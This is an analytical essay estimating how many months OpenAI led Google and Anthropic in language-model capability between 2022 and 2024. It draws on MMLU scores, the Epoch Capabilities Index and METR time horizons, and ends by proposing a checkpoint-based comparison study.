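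At a threshold of 78%, OpenAI led Google by about two months and Anthropic by about four. The date for Google is a publication date, because developers could not use the version of PaLM 2 that scored 78.3%. The lead over Anthropic depends heavily on the threshold. Claude 1.3 scored 77.0%, and outsiders were testing it by May 2023, so at 77% the lead is about two months. Because scores jump with each new model, a small change in the threshold can move the date by months. An instruction-tuned PaLM 2 scored 81.2%, but no Google model reached 83% until Gemini Ultra. Moving the threshold from 81% to 83% therefore increases OpenAI's lead over Google from about two months to nearly nine.

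At 86%, the lead over Anthropic was almost a year. It ended with Claude 3 Opus, for which Anthropic reported a 5-shot score of 86.8%. Google's date depends on the test setup:

- If Gemini Ultra's 90.0% from 32 reasoned answers counts, Google reached 86% when it announced Ultra, nearly nine months after GPT-4.
- If the model also had to be available to the public, the date moves to February 2024, about eleven months after GPT-4.
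- If only an ordinary 5-shot score counts, Ultra's 83.7% was too low, and the lead was longer still.

The setup also affects OpenAI's date. GPT-4 scored 83.7% in *GPT-Fathom*, so by that measure OpenAI had not reached 86% in March 2023 either.

### What changes with GPT-4's training date

Which lab reached 75% first depends on whether you date a model by when it finished training or by when its lab announced it. Google's Flan-PaLM scored 75.2% in a paper from October 2022, five months before OpenAI released GPT-4. But GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, so OpenAI had a model above 75% before Google published one, although Google may have finished Flan-PaLM some time before the paper came out.

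The two kinds of lead are related by how long each lab waited before release:

lead by training date = lead by release date + A's delay − B's delay

GPT-4's delay was about seven months. The rivals' delays are mostly unknown, so the table shows OpenAI's lead in months under three assumptions.

| Rival model | Score | Lead by release | If the rival waited 0 months | If it waited 3 months | If it waited 7 months |
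|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 78 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude 2 | 78 | 4 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 86 | 12 | 19 | 16 | 12 |

The "0 months" column counts from August 2022 to the rival's release date, as if Google and Anthropic had released their models on the day they finished training them. They can't have, so those figures are close to the maximum lead. If Anthropic had held Claude 2 back for as long as its first Claude, nine to twelve months, OpenAI would have reached 78% between two months before Anthropic and one month after it. Such a long delay is unlikely for Claude 2, because by 2023 Anthropic was competing for customers, but a delay of a few months is plausible.

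Even the date GPT-4 finished training is slightly too late as the date OpenAI reached lower scores. A model improves throughout its training, so GPT-4 must have passed 78% before it reached 86%, perhaps weeks before the run ended.

The choice between measuring by release date and by training date matters most for Anthropic at the level of GPT-3.5. OpenAI released code-davinci-002 on March 15, 2022, and Anthropic released Claude 364 days later. If Claude scored at least 69% on MMLU at launch, OpenAI's lead by release date was about a year or less. By training date, the lead could have been anything from a few months or less to most of a year, depending on how good the unreleased Claude already was in spring 2022.

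### A scale that joins many benchmarks

MMLU is a single exam, and no other test covers all the important models of the period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from many tests by assuming that each model has one level of capability, *C*, and each benchmark one level of difficulty, *D*:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Only differences between capabilities and difficulties matter, so the scale needs a reference point, which is WinoGrande, the pronoun test, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and Claude 2 has 1.40, which gives predicted WinoGrande scores of 83% and 80%. OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4, so the fit is decent but not exact.

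Benchmarks can be joined in this way because some models were tested on more than one of them. Suppose one model was tested on MMLU and GSM8K, and another on MMLU and WinoGrande. Their MMLU scores show which model is more capable, and their other scores then help show how hard GSM8K is compared with WinoGrande. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with fewer than four scores. Their statistical model used no information about dates or training compute, so the steady rise in capability they found over time comes from the scores. Google DeepMind paid for the work and employed two of the five researchers, but anyone can check the code.

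The curve also corrects for the fact that equal gaps in points can represent different gaps in capability. Near the top of a test, each extra point takes a larger improvement. With a slope of 1, going from 69% to 70% takes about 0.05 units of capability, and going from 89% to 90% takes about 0.11.

Dividing a gap on this scale by the rate of progress converts it into time. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a range of 0.45 to 0.67. At that rate, GPT-4's lead of 0.20 units over Claude 2 equals 4.4 months of progress. But progress was slower before April 2024, at about 0.35 units a year, which would make the same gap almost seven months.

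That figure estimates how much longer Anthropic needed to catch up after releasing Claude 2. Claude 2 came out four months after GPT-4, so OpenAI's total lead was about eleven months. Claude 3 Opus, with a capability of 1.67, passed GPT-4 almost twelve months after GPT-4's release. The agreement is encouraging, though the check isn't fully independent, because the models being compared were among those used to estimate the speed of progress.

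### Leads on the Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results come in. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. The numbers are otherwise arbitrary, so a model at 120 is not 20% better than one at 100.

The public index starts in 2023. For a study of long-run trends, Epoch AI extended it back to December 2021, which required including models with only three scores. The table uses that study for the 2021 and 2022 models and Epoch AI's newer figures for later ones. For the models from 2023 and early 2024 in the table that appear in both sets, the figures differ by less than half a point.

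| Model | Lab | Public date | Index | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 8, 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3–109.5 |
| InstructGPT | OpenAI | January 27, 2022 | 104.6 | 80.0–111.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | OpenAI | March 15, 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 29, 2022 | 111.0 | 89.9–116.4 |
| PaLM | Google | April 4, 2022 | 114.6 | 98.9–118.8 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 14, 2023 | 125.8 | 121.4–133.4 |
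| Claude 2 | Anthropic | July 11, 2023 | 119.4 | 115.7–125.4 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Google | December 6, 2023 | 116.7 | 113.9–121.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | March 4, 2024 | 126.9 | 124.5–131.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | May 14, 2024 | 127.1 | 124.3–131.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | 130.0 | 127.3–137.5 |

This table overstates OpenAI's lead over Google because it has no values for PaLM 2 or Gemini Ultra, which both beat GPT-3.5 on most tests. The first Google model in it to match GPT-3.5 is Gemini 1.5 Pro, which gives a lead of 26 months, most of it due to the missing data.

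Dividing the gap by the speed of progress gives a more sensible estimate. Before April 2024, the best models gained about 8 points a year, with a range of 6 to 11. PaLM was 4 points below GPT-3.5, which is about six months of progress, with a range of four to eight. At that rate, Google would have caught up around October 2022, when it published U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM. That makes the lead about half a year, much longer than the 20 days on MMLU. The estimates may differ because the index covers more skills. They may also differ because OpenAI used the name "GPT-3.5" for several models, so some of the scores may belong to a version newer than March 2022.

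The error ranges are too wide to show whether GPT-3.5 or PaLM was better. If GPT-3.5 was at the bottom of its range and PaLM at the top, PaLM was 14.5 points better, which would give Google a lead of almost two years. At the opposite extremes, GPT-3.5 was 23 points better, which would give OpenAI a lead of almost three years. Both errors are very unlikely to be that large in opposite directions, but a tie is well within the ranges.

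The evidence is stronger for GPT-4. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it. (Epoch AI counts to February 29, 2024, the date in Claude 3 Opus's version name. Counting to the public announcement adds four days.) The longest lead since then was 98 days, by OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and the typical leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

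But Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only one point, which is far less than the uncertainty in either score. If GPT-4's true score is at the top of its range, Anthropic did not pass it until an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.3 in October 2024, 19 months after GPT-4's release. If GPT-4's true score is near the bottom of its range and Claude 2's is near the top, Anthropic caught up in four months, but this conflicts with most direct comparisons, in which GPT-4 beat Claude 2. A lead of about a year fits the index best, though the index is also consistent with a lead several months shorter or longer.

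The index also implies that GPT-4 was 14 months ahead of Google, since the first Google model to score above it was the May 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro. That is probably an overestimate, because the index leaves out Gemini Ultra.

### Leads in the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then having models attempt the same tasks. A model's *time horizon* is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

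The figures that Epoch AI reproduces from METR include a few models from this period. The table gives them in minutes.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 2.5–9.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 0.6 | 0.2–1.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 8.6 | 4.2–16.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 6.4 | 2.9–12.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 18.7 | 9.5–34.4 |

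GPT-4's time horizon was about nine times as long as that of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a much larger difference than their exam scores suggest. At GPT-4's level, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic was again about a year. If Claude 3 Opus was really a little below GPT-4, which the uncertainty range of its estimate allows, the lead lasted 15 months, until Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the higher level of GPT-4 Turbo, Anthropic was seven and a half months behind.

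METR's figures here include no Claude model older than Claude 3 Opus, so Anthropic might have reached GPT-4's level sooner. Ho and colleagues' work makes that less likely. They found that capability on their scale predicts time horizons fairly well, with this formula:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The formula gives 1.8 minutes for Claude 2 and 3.8 for GPT-4. It is rough, since GPT-4's measured value is 5.4 minutes, but it puts Claude 2 well behind. The same figures include no Google model from before 2025, so they can't be used to calculate OpenAI's lead over Google in 2022 or 2023.

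### Objections to these calculations

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the semiconductor and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, objects to using one set of benchmarks for all of AI's recent history. It argues that people design each benchmark to separate the models of its time, and that developers then improve on it until almost every new model does well. It instead compares models within three eras: early scaling from 2022 to 2024, then reasoning, then agents that carry out tasks. For the early era, it uses GSM8K, HumanEval, TriviaQA and a harder version of MMLU.

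This is a good argument against putting GPT-3.5 and a 2026 model on the same line. It matters less for OpenAI's early lead, because every model from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus belongs to the first era. The newer benchmarks are still of limited use for measuring that lead, because a test that both GPT-4 and Claude 2 fail almost completely can't show which was better. METR's longer tasks have the same limitation for models that could manage only a few minutes of work.

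The number of months each point represents also changes over time. In 2026, Epoch AI found that the best models with downloadable weights were on average 8 points and four months behind the best closed models. At the rate scores were rising in 2022 and 2023, 8 points would have represented about a year. Applying the 2026 rate to GPT-4's lead over Claude 2 would therefore greatly underestimate that lead in months.

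Some of the index values are also odd, which shows how thin the early data is. The extended version of the index placed Claude Instant, Anthropic's cheaper model, about two points above Claude 2. It also placed GPT-3.5 above InstructGPT by 14 points, or about 20 months of progress at the average speed, though OpenAI had made InstructGPT its default model only 47 days earlier. That jump was probably at least partly real, because OpenAI had changed the base model. It shows that a lab can open or close a large gap with a single release, which an average speed can't predict.

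The most serious objection is that leads differ by skill. In competition mathematics, OpenAI's model was the first to solve 19% of the problems, in March 2022. Google's Minerva was the first to reach 34%, that June, and OpenAI released nothing at that level until GPT-4, nine months later. If we compare when the models were trained instead of when they were released, Google's lead at 34% shrinks to two months or a little more.

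OpenAI's code-davinci-002 solved 47% of the HumanEval programming problems on the first try in March 2022. Google's PaLM, released three weeks later, solved 26%. Google's Gemini Pro solved about 60% in December 2023. Google could have crossed 47% at any time between its two models, so OpenAI's lead was anywhere from three weeks to 21 months.

A single capability number averages over such differences. Ho and colleagues found the same problem in later models. Claude did better than their formula predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Gemini did the reverse.

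### When the lead ended

By October 2024, most of OpenAI's lead was gone. That month, the investment firm Air Street Capital found in its yearly *State of AI* report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5, Grok 2 and Llama 3.1 had equaled GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, or narrowly beaten it on some benchmarks (summarized in Kahn 2024, *OpenAI's lead over other AI companies has largely vanished*). OpenAI still had an advantage in reasoning because of o1, which it had previewed in September.

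A yearly report can only show that the lead had ended by the time it came out, but the index suggests an earlier date. Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed GPT-4 at the start of March 2024. An updated GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 in April, less than a point above Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o reached 128.8 in May, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 130.0 in June. These differences are too small to establish whose model was best in any given week, but they show that OpenAI no longer had a clear lead over Anthropic.

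At about the same time, in late March, Claude 3 Opus took first place in Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by blind votes. So the long lead that began with GPT-4 ended in the first half of 2024, probably by March. OpenAI then took the lead again with its reasoning models. O1-mini and o1 each led the index for more than three months, which was long by later standards but much shorter than GPT-4's lead.

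### A study that could settle the question

A better study would test *checkpoints*, the copies of a model that a lab saves during training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would each provide dated checkpoints from 2021 to early 2024, including those of unreleased models, and an outside auditor would check the dates against the training records. The study would run the same tests on every checkpoint. A lab's date for a given score would be the date of its first checkpoint to reach that score, so the result would no longer depend on when the lab published or released a model.

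The test questions would have to be new. That is easy to arrange, because an old model can't have trained on questions that someone writes today, as long as they don't require knowledge of later events. There would also have to be enough of them. If two models each answer a share *p* of *n* questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, the typical chance error in the gap between them is:

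√(2p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For two models that score near 69%, about 4,300 questions would reduce the standard error of the difference between their scores to one point, enough to make a two-point gap fairly convincing. Testing both models on the same questions usually reduces the number needed, because models tend to get the same hard questions wrong.

Each model would also need equally good prompts. A fair method would be to give separate teams equal time with each model and let them use practice questions to choose its prompts and answer format. This would avoid the problem in HELM, where a single format suited some models much better than others.

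Finally, people would rate answers to requests that did not come from any one lab's customers, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Experts would have to judge the difficult answers, since ordinary voters miss mistakes. The lead-time formula works here too, but the level would be a particular model, such as text-davinci-002, instead of a score. A rival would reach that level on the date when raters first preferred its answers at least half the time.

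Outsiders can now do only a small part of this. OpenAI has withdrawn its 2022 models, and the public never had access to the 2022 version of PaLM or the spring 2022 version of Claude. Some slightly newer models stayed available longer. As recently as 2026, Cloutier and colleagues ran closed models, apparently including GPT-3.5 Turbo, through fixed API versions for their comparison of the early era. Models with downloadable weights, such as OPT and Llama 2, are still available, and researchers could use them to link new tests to old scores.

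Human ratings are possible where someone saved the models' answers. Stanford's HELM published the answers it collected, so experts could still compare text-davinci-002 with Anthropic's research model without knowing which model wrote which answer. But those answers are mostly short, and nobody can now give the two models better prompts or longer tasks, such as writing a letter.

Further evidence has to come from the labs, which could run their old checkpoints on new questions if they kept the files. The cost would be modest because the models are already trained. The most useful test would compare Anthropic's Claude from spring 2022 with text-davinci-002, because estimates of OpenAI's lead over Anthropic at that level range from almost nothing to a year.
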